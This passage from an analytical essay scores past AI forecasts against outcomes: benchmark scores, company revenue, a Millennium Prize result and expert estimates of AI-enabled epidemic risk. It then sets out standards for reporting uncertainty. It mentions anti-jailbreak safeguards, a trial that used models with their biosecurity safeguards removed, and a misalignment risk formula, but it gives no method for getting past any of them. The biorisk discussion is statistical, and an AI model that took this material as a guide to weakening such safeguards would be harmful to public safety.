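| 2030 | 52% | 75% | 93% | 94% by September 2026 |

The 2025 result fell just inside the range. The 2027 result is already far above it, with more than a year to go. Fitting a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) to the three 2027 figures gives about a 2% chance of a score of 94% or more. The public's median forecasts were much lower than the experts', at 38% for 2027 and 50% for 2030.

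LEAP respondents had a more recent baseline than AI Digest's and less time to forecast over, yet their median for the end of 2025 was 31%, against AI Digest's 40%. The difference in baselines may explain their lower median. LEAP showed them a score of 19% from Epoch AI's own tests, whereas AI Digest used OpenAI's 24% for o3, a model that scored at most 18.7% when Epoch AI tested it. LEAP's baseline was the better measurement but led to a worse forecast because scores jumped soon after its survey, with Google's Gemini 2.5 reaching 29% in August 2025.

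Forecasters also underestimated progress in programming. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd, who had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. The set contained only 15 problems, so each additional problem solved raises a model's score by nearly seven points.

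Panellists later raised their expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May 2026. Panellists forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The starting figure was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

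Superforecasters had expected less AI progress than the experts in the XPT, but they no longer did. Their median on the same question was 3.5 hours, and they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. Since mid-2025, they had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had.

### A Millennium Prize problem

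The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize. In 2025, when mathematicians had solved only one, LEAP asked experts for the probability that AI would solve another or substantially assist in solving it. The question had a yes-or-no outcome, so each expert gave one probability for each date. The quartiles below therefore show how much the experts disagreed and are not forecast intervals.

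| By the end of | Lower quartile of experts | Median expert | Upper quartile of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% |

In September 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. This result alone does not show that the median expert, at 10%, was badly calibrated, but it is evidence for the forecasts of experts who gave the event a higher probability. The upper-quartile forecast for 2027 was about seven times the lower-quartile one.

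Most forecasters were surprised. Todd had given it a 7% chance by December 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median estimate of when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Some LEAP panellists gave low figures because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. They were partly forecasting the award, which could come years after the solution.

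Panellists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems and would do so within a year to 18 months. OpenAI produced the result 20 months after his statement. Panellists with low forecasts argued that the problems need new concepts, which they thought current AI systems could not produce.

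### How much of the spread is disagreement

A group's forecasts can be spread out because each expert is unsure or because the experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues fit a distribution to each expert's three percentiles, combine the distributions into one and split its variance:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

Across all LEAP questions where the two can be separated, 49% of the variation in forecasts came from experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. For example, if one expert forecasts 20 and another forecasts 40, each with a standard deviation of 10, then each expert's own variance is 100 and the variance of the two means is also 100, so disagreement accounts for half of the total variance of 200.

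If 49% of the variance in the combined distribution is the experts' own uncertainty, a typical expert's standard deviation is 70% of the combined one. If the combined distribution is also correct and follows a bell curve, a 90% interval with the same centre but only the typical expert's width would contain the outcome about 75% of the time. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median expert's 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%. In the combined distribution they were 7% and 35%, a range over 40% wider.

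Combining distributions this way is not always best. Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that a combination of well-calibrated forecasts can itself be poorly calibrated. If experts differ only because each has seen different evidence, adding all their disagreement to the range makes it too wide. On FrontierMath, however, a wider range for 2027 would have helped.

### Bullish forecasters and company leaders

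Todd compared 18 months of progress with forecasts from several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were usually a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that something they promised within six months would arrive in six to 18 months. Hassabis's forecast was more accurate than that.

Superforecasters also underestimated revenue growth. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies together may prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected little change so far in GDP or employment.

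*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted much faster progress. It describes AI taking over programming and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantitative measures in their scenario had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. The result depends on the averaging method because some categories contain more predictions than others. When every prediction counts equally, the mean for 2025 is also 75% and the median is 84%.

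The errors in *AI 2027* differ by subject in much the same way as AI Digest's. *AI 2027* forecast a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%. It forecast that the leading company's annualised revenue would be $18 billion by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's was about $20 billion. Lifland also helped to run the AI Digest survey, so the two sets of forecasts may share some assumptions. Todd points out that the scenario describes what its writers considered the most likely course of events, which was earlier than their median forecast. Such a scenario should predict events too early more than half the time.

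In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each harder one. By 13 August, AI had clearly managed two of the ten, according to Cotra's scoring on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). Claude models had finished Pokémon games, and several systems had solved every problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Two more were arguable, since AI could probably make a simple visual novel to the required standard and had proved results worthy of a leading mathematics journal, though perhaps without being able to write the paper unaided. AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests.

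Cotra concludes that milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. The number of tasks completed is weaker evidence. By mid-August, AI had completed between two and four of the ten tasks. A calibrated forecaster would expect nearly four by then if each task were equally likely to be completed in any month of the year. But AI improves during the year, so more of the chance should lie in the later months, and two to four by August may be slightly ahead of schedule. Cotra also notes that the tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

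### Why the errors might fall on one side

When a quantity is rising fast, an outdated baseline is nearly always too low, so forecasts based on it should be underestimates. Outdated baselines explain a substantial part of the misses on Cybench and revenue. The effect is limited, though, and a baseline can also be too high if the first measurement was more generous than the one used to resolve the question, as with SWE-bench Verified and o3's FrontierMath score.

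People who doubt that a trend will last also underestimate progress, but only if the trend continues. Todd's forecasts halfway between the slow and fast trends would have been too high had AI returned to its older pace. Some LEAP panellists thought that the fastest progress on FrontierMath was over. Many forecasters share this doubt, so the resulting errors are in the same direction, and a change in trend could reverse them all.

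Forecast errors that are symmetric as ratios are lopsided in dollars, as they were for technology costs. Compounding growth therefore makes underestimates of revenue larger than overestimates, but it does not by itself make underestimates more frequent.

A forecaster who adds a fixed amount each year will always underestimate compounding growth. The companies' revenue rose from about $1.7 billion in late 2023 to $6.4 billion a year later. Adding the same amount again gives $11 billion for the end of 2025, and multiplying by the same factor gives $24 billion. AI Digest's median forecast of $16 billion lies between the two. Actual revenue exceeded both, so even a forecaster who had correctly followed the compounding trend would have been too low.

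The 100% cap on benchmark scores affects forecasts differently depending on how close a score is to it. Todd at first missed that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, with quick gains in the middle and slow ones near the top, so a forecaster who expects equal gains in percentage points will be too low in the middle of the curve and too high near its end. The cap also limits how far an outcome can exceed a high forecast. AI reached 94% on FrontierMath more than four years before 2030, but that score is only one point above the experts' 75th percentile for that year.

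Extrapolating the curve would not have guaranteed a good FrontierMath forecast either. From June 2024 to April 2025 the best score rose from 1% to 19%, so the odds of solving a problem grew about 22-fold in ten months. Growth at that rate would have brought the score to 77% at the end of 2025 and 98% in September 2026, but the actual scores were 41% and 94%. Epoch AI's analyst had also considered about 75% a reasonable forecast for the end of 2025, partly because three-quarters of the benchmark's problems are at graduate level or below.

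The overestimate of public concern has other causes. The forecasters, most of whom worked on AI or followed it closely, expected public interest to grow nearly as fast as the technology. They had only a few months of Gallup polls to work from, with shares below half a per cent, and many seem to have picked round numbers such as 1% or 2%.

### Which forecasts get scored early

Known misses are mostly underestimates partly because analysts can identify underestimates sooner. LEAP panellists forecast the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030. A record score can only rise, so an analyst knows a forecast was too low as soon as a model beats it, but can't know it was too high until the end of 2030. If a calibrated panellist answers 20 such questions, about five outcomes should eventually exceed their 75th percentile and about five should fall below their 25th. After a year, an analyst may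 find two of the first group but can't find any of the second, so every known miss is an underestimate.

Several of the clearest examples, including LEAP's forecasts for FrontierMath in 2027 and LiveCodeBench Pro in 2030, are forecasts that AI can beat early but cannot fall short of until the date arrives. Both of Todd's own misses were on forecasts for the end of 2026 that AI had already overtaken. Cotra's tasks can also succeed early but cannot fail before December. The early misses are still informative, because AI beat some of these forecasts by a wide margin and years ahead of the date, but their direction is little evidence of how the open questions will resolve.

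Choosing famous predictions creates the opposite bias, because bold claims with close dates attract attention that cautious ones seldom get. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI, and four of the five settled by September had failed because they predicted too much. One was Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.

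AI Digest avoided both problems by fixing its questions in advance and settling them all on the same date. Its seven numerical outcomes give the fairest record of the period, though a short one. Forecasters clearly underestimated three of them and clearly overestimated two. LEAP will produce a longer record of the same kind as its questions come due. Its median expert expects driverless cars to provide 7% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 20% in 2030, and if those figures are too high, scoring will not show the error until those years.

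## Expert forecasts of biological risk from AI

Most forecasts of disasters can't be checked within a few years, unlike forecasts of test scores and revenue, because disasters are rare and may never happen. Researchers can still check part of a disaster forecast if people state separately when they expect AI to gain a dangerous capability and how much harm they expect once it has. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, collected forecasts of this kind about epidemics, and researchers could soon compare one part of them with what happened.

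### The yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Respondents estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again under 13 scenarios, each with AI gaining a particular capability by early 2026, such as matching the best of five expert teams on a specialist test. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME.

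| Scenario | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best expert team on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers, and some of the other capabilities raised the estimates by about as much. The safeguards were protections against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), a requirement that leading models keep their weights private, and a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Based on the median estimates, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk if companies and governments adopted them. With a 50% chance of adoption, the risk would be about 0.8%.

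The institute's chart puts a 95% confidence interval around each group median, but individual answers can differ far more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 77 forecasters a similar question, but also counted outbreaks that did more than $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, and the 25th and 75th percentiles of respondents were 0.005% and 1%. A quarter of the panel therefore expected such an outbreak at most once in 20,000 years, and another quarter expected one at least once in 100 years. Because the quartiles differ 200-fold, the group's estimate depends heavily on how an analyst combines the individual answers.

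### The capability that arrived early

Respondents also forecast when AI would reach each capability. The institute and SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the expert teams on the specialist test by April 2025. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the study, reports that the median respondent had expected this after 2030. Experts and superforecasters both typically expected the capabilities in 2030 or later, so the outcome came at least five years before the centre of both groups' distributions. The institute thinks AI has probably reached a second capability on its list as well.

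A respondent's median alone does not show whether the outcome fell outside their 90% interval. If someone's median was six years away and they gave the capability the same chance of arriving each month until it arrived, they would have put the chance of arrival within three months of the survey at about 3%, so April 2025 would fall below their 5th percentile. Someone with the same median but more weight on the first year could have had a 90% interval that included April 2025. The institute's chart of arrival dates shows how medians differ between respondents, so it cannot establish whether the outcome fell outside their individual intervals.

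The respondents' forecasts for this test all concern the same event, so they give one observation about calibration. Analysts also find events that arrive earlier than forecast before they find other kinds of misses. Even so, five years is a large error for a forecast made a few months before the outcome.

The forecasters erred partly because they did not know what AI could do at the time, a problem similar to the outdated baselines in AI Digest's survey. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a co-author of the study, was already testing AI systems on the same questions, but TIME reports that the forecasters did not know about these tests. Testing the models before surveying the forecasters, and telling them the scores, would probably have reduced the error.

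### Arrival of the capability and harm once it exists

An error in the arrival date matters because the total risk depends on it:

risk in a year = (chance the capability exists × risk if it does) + (chance it does not × risk if it does not)

A forecaster in the group Samotsvety (2024) calculated a 40% chance of AI causing a million deaths. The forecaster gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, and put the chance of a million deaths at 70% if it arrived and 20% if it did not, which gives 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%.

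The same formula shows how an error in the forecast date of a capability changes the estimated yearly risk. As a hypothetical example, suppose the risk of an epidemic is 0.2% a year without the capability and 2% with it.

| Chance that the capability exists in 2028 | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29% |
| 20% | 0.56% |
| 50% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 2% |

A forecaster who gave the capability a 5% chance of existing by 2028, when it had already arrived, would underestimate the risk about sevenfold, even if both harm estimates were right. The error affects only the years between the actual and expected arrival. If the forecaster was sure the capability would arrive in 2031 and it came in 2026, the forecast risk for 2026 through 2030 would total 1% instead of nearly 10%.

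A date range that is too narrow causes a similar error in the risk estimate even when its centre is right. Suppose the forecaster's distribution for the arrival date is a bell curve centred on the start of 2031. With a standard deviation of two years, the chance that the capability exists at the start of 2028 is 7%, and the risk for that year is 0.33%. With a standard deviation of four years, the chance is 23% and the risk is 0.61%. Doubling the width nearly doubles the risk, because the risk in years before the median depends on the early tail.

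Once the capability has arrived, the harm estimate matters most. Suppose forecasters put the risk with the capability at 2%, but the true figure is 0.5%. A forecaster who gave the capability a 5% chance of arriving overestimates the overall risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while one who knows it exists overestimates the risk by 1.5 points. Researchers can check the arrival date by testing models, as they did within months in this study, but they have no comparable way to check the harm estimate.

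The published medians are consistent with the formula only if respondents thought the capability was unlikely to arrive early. If the risk with the capability is 1.5% and the overall risk is 0.3%, the chance of the capability can be at most 20%, and at 20% the risk without it would be zero. If the chance is 5%, the risk without the capability would be about 0.24%. Medians from different people need not fit the formula exactly, but late expected dates are consistent with a low baseline.

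### Breaking down the harm estimate

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) divides the harm from one kind of event, an epidemic started by a lone attacker or very small group, into steps. The model multiplies the number of people with the necessary skills by the share who would try, the share who would escape detection, the share of attacks that would spread and a factor for deaths. Righetti's condition requires a randomised trial to show that AI raises the share of science graduates with the relevant laboratory skills by ten percentage points, and an expert panel to find AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory, which is stricter than requiring a test score.

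| Yearly chance of such an epidemic | Without the capability | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, median and 90% interval | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Reviewers, median and 90% interval | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

The upper ends of Righetti's intervals are about 70 and 85 times the lower ends. Intervals this wide are hard to avoid when a forecast multiplies several uncertain factors. If four independent factors have lognormal errors, and each has a 90% interval from a third of its median to three times its median, the 90% interval for their product runs from a ninth of its median to nine times its median, an 81-fold range. A forecaster who gives a narrow range for the product is implicitly claiming either that they know the factors very well or that the errors offset one another.

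The reviewers were six subject experts and five superforecasters. Their ranges use the median response for each percentile, so the ranges leave out much of the disagreement between reviewers. The reviewers estimated that the capability would raise the risk about sixfold, compared with about sevenfold for Righetti and fivefold for the institute's experts. This agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be, because the reviewers had Righetti's report and Righetti used data from a forecasting survey.

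### A trial of what language models add

A model that scores well on a specialist test may not be able to help a beginner in a laboratory. In 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt a set of laboratory tasks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several language models from that summer, some without their biosecurity safeguards. Before the results were in, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete the three core tasks.

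| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to about five of 76 people and four of 77. A forecast of 27% implies about 21 successes, and chance cannot plausibly explain a result of only four. The trial is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help at all. If they had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect about three times in four. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, also notes that high failure rates in both groups reduced the trial's statistical power.

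The institute's forecasters underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated its practical help to novices. Prieto considered whether the Metaculus questions showed a similar split, between progress on well-defined tests and effects in the world, and doubted that they did. This trial is one case that supports such a split. Superforecasters, who again expected less than the experts, came closest to the result, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

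Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the results and each other's forecasts. On the risk of an outbreak, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, which moved the median from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range between the quartiles narrowed considerably, so the forecasters agreed more closely, which may or may not mean they were more accurate.

The forecasters also predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the language-model group's success rate was 7% in 2026, with quartiles of 6% and 7.5%, and 11% in 2030. The quartiles show only how much the forecasters disagreed. As a 50% interval for the result, 6% to 7.5% would be too narrow even if the true success rate were known to be 7%, because chance alone would put the result for a group of 77 people outside that range more than half the time. Models have improved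 greatly since mid-2025, so a repeat would be informative.

### Objections to the conditional estimates

Nobody can score the 1.5% directly, because there are no resolved cases. Even if AI had the capability throughout, the chance of ten years without an epidemic would be 97% at a yearly risk of 0.3% and 86% at 1.5%, so a decade without one would hardly favour either number. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) finds the existing research behind such estimates early and often speculative. It argues that a confident answer needs a sound account of how AI would increase the risk and a robust way to test it. Active Site's trial tests one part of such an account, the help a novice gets in the laboratory.

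The wording and order of questions can also influence the answers. Someone who goes through 13 scenarios about dangerous capabilities learns what worries the researchers and may feel that each scenario calls for a higher estimate. A scenario in which AI gains a capability by early 2026 also implies fast progress in general, so part of the increase may reflect other things that AI could then do. Estimates also depend on how a catastrophe is defined. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites an expert estimate of 0.3% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2030. A loss of $100 billion is a much lower threshold than a million deaths,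 and the panels differ, so the gap may not reflect different beliefs about the same event.

Interest in the subject probably influenced who took part. The institute recruited from leading biology laboratories, a consortium of engineering biologists, think tanks, and workshops on AI and biosecurity. It invited about 1,500 experts to a survey that could take 5 to 15 hours, and 46 finished it. People who already worry about AI and biology are more likely to give up that much time. Recruitment may also explain why experts and superforecasters gave similar estimates in the 2025 study but not in the XPT. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the XPT experts' median estimate of the risk of an engineered-pathogen catastrophe was 3%, against 0.8% for superforecasters. But wider recruitment would not necessarily lower the figures, since the virologists predicted a far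 higher success rate for novices than the biosecurity experts did.

According to TIME, the institute's researchers reply that the direction of the results matters even if the exact numbers are doubtful. Comparing each person's answers with and without a capability cancels some biases, such as a general tendency to give high numbers. The later survey also supports the direction, since every group gave a higher outbreak risk when asked to imagine a trial in which more novices succeeded. The rise was smaller, though. If 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without, the median forecast of the risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a success rate five times as high roughly doubled the forecast. At a 50% success rate with language models, it reached 1.3%.

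The 1.5% also implies that experts should raise their estimates when they learn that AI has passed the test, so researchers can check whether they do. TIME reported that the institute planned to survey the same experts again for this purpose. For now, the closest evidence is the first round of Parry and colleagues' survey, conducted months after o3's result became public. The median was still 0.3%, although the question counted more kinds of outbreak. The two panels differed in make-up, some respondents may not have known about the result, and Anthropic had by then activated biological safeguards on a new model. But if forecasters had treated the test as the 2025 estimates implied, the median should have been well above 0.3%, so 1.5% is probably too high as a summary of what informed people believed once AI had passed it.

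## How an AI risk forecast should report its uncertainty

The biological-risk panel's figures of 0.3% and 1.5% are hard to interpret without the definition of the epidemic, the year, the spread of the answers and the condition attached to the higher figure. Many published estimates of AI risk leave out at least one of these. Under a reporting standard, forecasters would define the quantity and date, give several quantiles and the chances of passing named thresholds, and report the mean beside the median where tails are fat. They would also report each forecaster's uncertainty separately from the disagreement between forecasters, the method's past errors in each direction, and the assumptions behind any conditional number.

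### The event and the date

A CBS News headline from September 2026 reads *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. "More than 10%" fits both 11% and 90%. "Could kill" might mean that AI will be able to kill everyone or that it will do so. The headline also gives no date. In the XPT, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction was 150 times as high for 2100 as for 2030, so an undated figure can hardly be compared with any other.

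A forecast of a precisely defined milestone can still mislead if its summary leaves out what the milestone means. ForecastBench is a test that compares AI forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. In a February 2026 blog post, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat this benchmark by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that the post left out most of the doubts, described in the full report, that forecasters had about what such a win would signify. One respondent noted that with repeated tests of many systems, one will eventually pass by luck. If a system had a 5% chance of a lucky pass at each test, 26 independent tests in a year would produce at least one pass 74% of the time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters'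 services, so it has an interest in the matter, but its complaint is fair because many of those who gave early dates did not think the milestone meant that AI had become the better forecaster.

### Quantiles, thresholds and the mean

A median alone doesn't show how surprised a forecaster should be by the outcome. For example, AI matched the expert biology teams years before the median respondent's date, and the 5th and 25th percentiles would have shown how far into the early tail of the forecasts that result fell. A forecaster can give the same information as the chance that the capability will exist by the end of each year, which is also the form required for a yearly risk calculation.

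For losses, the chances of exceeding specific thresholds matter more than percentiles. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.5% chance that human-caused epidemics will kill more than 100,000 people in a given year, a 0.2% chance of more than a million deaths and a 0.08% chance of more than ten million. The median death toll is zero, and so is the 99th percentile. These chances fit a power law with a tail exponent of 0.4. If the power law holds up to the whole human population, the mean is about 730,000 deaths a year, but if no epidemic could kill more than 80 million people, the mean is about 46,000. A reader who sees only the median, or only one of the means, would not know that most of the expected loss depends on an assumption about events nobody has observed. As with IT budgets, the forecaster should therefore report the mean beside the median and state the maximum loss assumed.

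### One panel, three summaries

Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The median is 1%, the average is 5.3% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.4%. To calculate the geometric mean of odds, an analyst converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), takes the fifth root of their product and converts the result back to a probability. The table shows how each summary changes if one expert answers differently.

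| Panel | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 1% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| Highest answer is 60%, not 20% | 1% | 2.0% | 13.3% |
| Lowest answer is 0.001%, not 0.1% | 1% | 0.6% | 5.3% |

The average is right for someone who thinks one of the five experts has the correct model of the world but has no idea which, because each model then has a 1 in 5 chance of being correct. It also suits decisions about expected losses, which rise in proportion to the probability. But three-quarters of the 5.3% average comes from a single expert. A reader who gives that expert a 1 in 20 chance of being right, and divides the rest equally among the other four, gets 2.6%.

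The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if all five are estimating the same thing with errors that are as likely to double the odds as to halve them. It also responds consistently to new evidence, because it doubles when every expert's odds double, whereas the odds implied by the average rise only 1.8 times. But it depends heavily on tiny answers, and a single answer of 0% makes the result zero. Tiny answers are also unreliable, as the gap between odds and percentages in the XPT's public survey showed.

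The median is the safest summary if some experts may have misread the question or exaggerated to make a point. But it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried experts are, so it would still be 1% if the top two had both answered 90%.

None of these allows for experts who know different things. Suppose five experts all start from 0.1%, and each finds evidence that raises their estimate to 1%, which multiplies the odds by about ten. If the five pieces of evidence are independent, together they multiply the odds by about 100,000, and someone who had seen all five should be 99% sure. If the experts have all read the same argument, the combined estimate should still be 1%.

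In forecasting tournaments, crowd members have often held separate evidence. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that researchers began with plain means and medians, then developed more complex formulas that pushed the results further towards the extremes. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* describes a formula that gives more weight to forecasters who have better records and update often, keeps only the most recent 30% of forecasts, averages them and then sharpens the result to correct the crowd's under-confidence. Sharpening usually moves a probability away from 50%, so it would lower a 5% risk estimate. That is a poor default for AI catastrophe because, as the example of the five experts shows, separate evidence can justify raising a small probability. Experts on AI risk also share many of the same arguments,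 which weakens the case for moving the average in either direction.

No accepted theory settles how to combine expert forecasts. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research in *Aggregating predictions from experts* and found no consensus on the best method, and only marginal gains from elaborate methods over equal weights. Cooke's method, a well-known alternative, gives more weight to experts whose probability distributions better match observed outcomes and can drop those who score badly. It would probably make little difference to forecasts of long-range AI risk, because forecasters' accuracy on the XPT's resolved questions was almost unrelated to their views on extinction.

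A record of unlikely events would be more useful evidence. Suppose an analyst collects 100 independent yes-or-no questions on which experts disagreed as widely as these five. The chance that four or more of the events happen is about 5% if the geometric mean is right and about 75% if the average is right. AI milestones that most experts thought unlikely could supply such questions, although milestones that depend on the same technical advance are not independent. Until someone builds that record, a panel should publish all the individual estimates and name the method behind any single figure.

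Reporting experts' answers separately is just as important when they give full distributions. McAndrew and colleagues cite a proof that averaging calibrated distributions that differ always produces one that is too wide. Experts' own ranges are usually too narrow, though, and in that case the extra width partly corrects the error. Readers can decide whether to keep the extra width only if the panel reports each expert's own uncertainty apart from the disagreement between experts, as LEAP did when it found that each contributed about half.

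### What a range around a probability means

You can check whether a 90% interval for a cost contains the final cost, but you can't check a range of 1% to 5% for the probability of a one-off event this way, because the event will either happen or not. Researchers still ask for such ranges. In *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, each participant gives a lower bound, a best estimate and an upper bound for the probability that a single claim is true. Such a range could mean several things, so the forecaster needs to specify which.

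The interval reported with an AI risk forecast may describe how much a panel's experts disagree, or how far the panel's median might move with different experts. Neither measures how unsure any one expert is.

For a single forecaster, the most useful meaning of uncertainty about a probability is how far their estimate might move after they learn more, such as the results of a particular experiment. The average of the possible future estimates, weighted by their chances, must equal the present one. For example, a forecaster at 1% might expect a 20% chance of moving to 4% and an 80% chance of moving to 0.25%, since 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.25% = 1%. Someone who says "1%, though it could easily be 10%" is probably inconsistent, because even a one-in-ten chance of moving to 10% accounts for the entire 1%, so every other possibility would have to lead to zero.

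A range can also describe an unknown rate, as in Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic. With the AI capability, the median was 1.0% and the 90% interval was 0.15% to 13%. The chance of an epidemic in any one year is the mean of the possible rates, which is roughly 2.5% if the rate follows a lognormal distribution with that median and about that spread. Quoting the 1% median as the risk for next year therefore understates it by more than half, even if the whole distribution is correct.

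### Past misses and conditions

A forecaster who reports a range should also report how earlier ranges from the same method performed. For example: "Of 20 earlier 80% intervals for AI test scores, 13 contained the outcome, five were too low and two were too high. Nine more questions are open." The record should include open questions because forecasts that were too low are often found out years before those that were too high. It should also count each subject separately, since opposite errors cancelled out in the pooled Metaculus results. A forecaster can use the direction of past errors to set a lopsided interval, but this is justified only if the cause of those errors is likely to recur.

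A panel's forecast of a catastrophe has no track record, but the panel can report how accurate it has been on some parts of that forecast, such as when AI would reach a given capability or how much it would help novices in a laboratory.

A forecast that gives a conditional estimate should also report the probability of the condition and the estimate without it. It should also note what else the condition implies, since the early arrival of one capability suggests fast progress in general. An analyst who multiplies the whole increase in risk by the probability that this capability arrives early would attribute the effects of many capabilities to it.

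### The scenario question that changed its meaning

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The published report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. But the survey had asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was.

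In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal shows that the same person should give different answers to a direct question about progress, a question about the panel's most common choice and a question about vote shares. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expected vote share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. That is the expert's best answer to the vote-share question if the organisers score by squared error, as LEAP does. If they scored by absolute error, the best answer would be the median outcome, 20%.

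Respondents probably did not work this out. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster later admitted answering the wrong question. The published 23% could be a mixture of probabilities and vote shares in unknown proportions. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario, and the same wording appears in its *Introducing LEAP*.

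The correction describes the question accurately, but it cannot establish what respondents meant. The institute's researchers defended the design because nobody can objectively score a direct question about "rapid progress", whereas a vote in 2030 gives a result they can use to reward accuracy. They also said that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings because each rested on several pieces of evidence. Both points are reasonable, but readers were likely to quote the rapid-scenario figure alone, since it was the closest the survey came to a general forecast of AI progress. titotal proposes asking each expert directly for the probability of each scenario, then asking scorable questions about the panel's vote. This would add a little work for respondents, but it would separate their beliefs about AI from their beliefs about other experts.

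### Anthropic's risk ratings

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of 15 July. It grades its claims in words such as "low", "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". For misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended, Anthropic defines risk as expected catastrophic harm and splits it into parts:

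risk = chance that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

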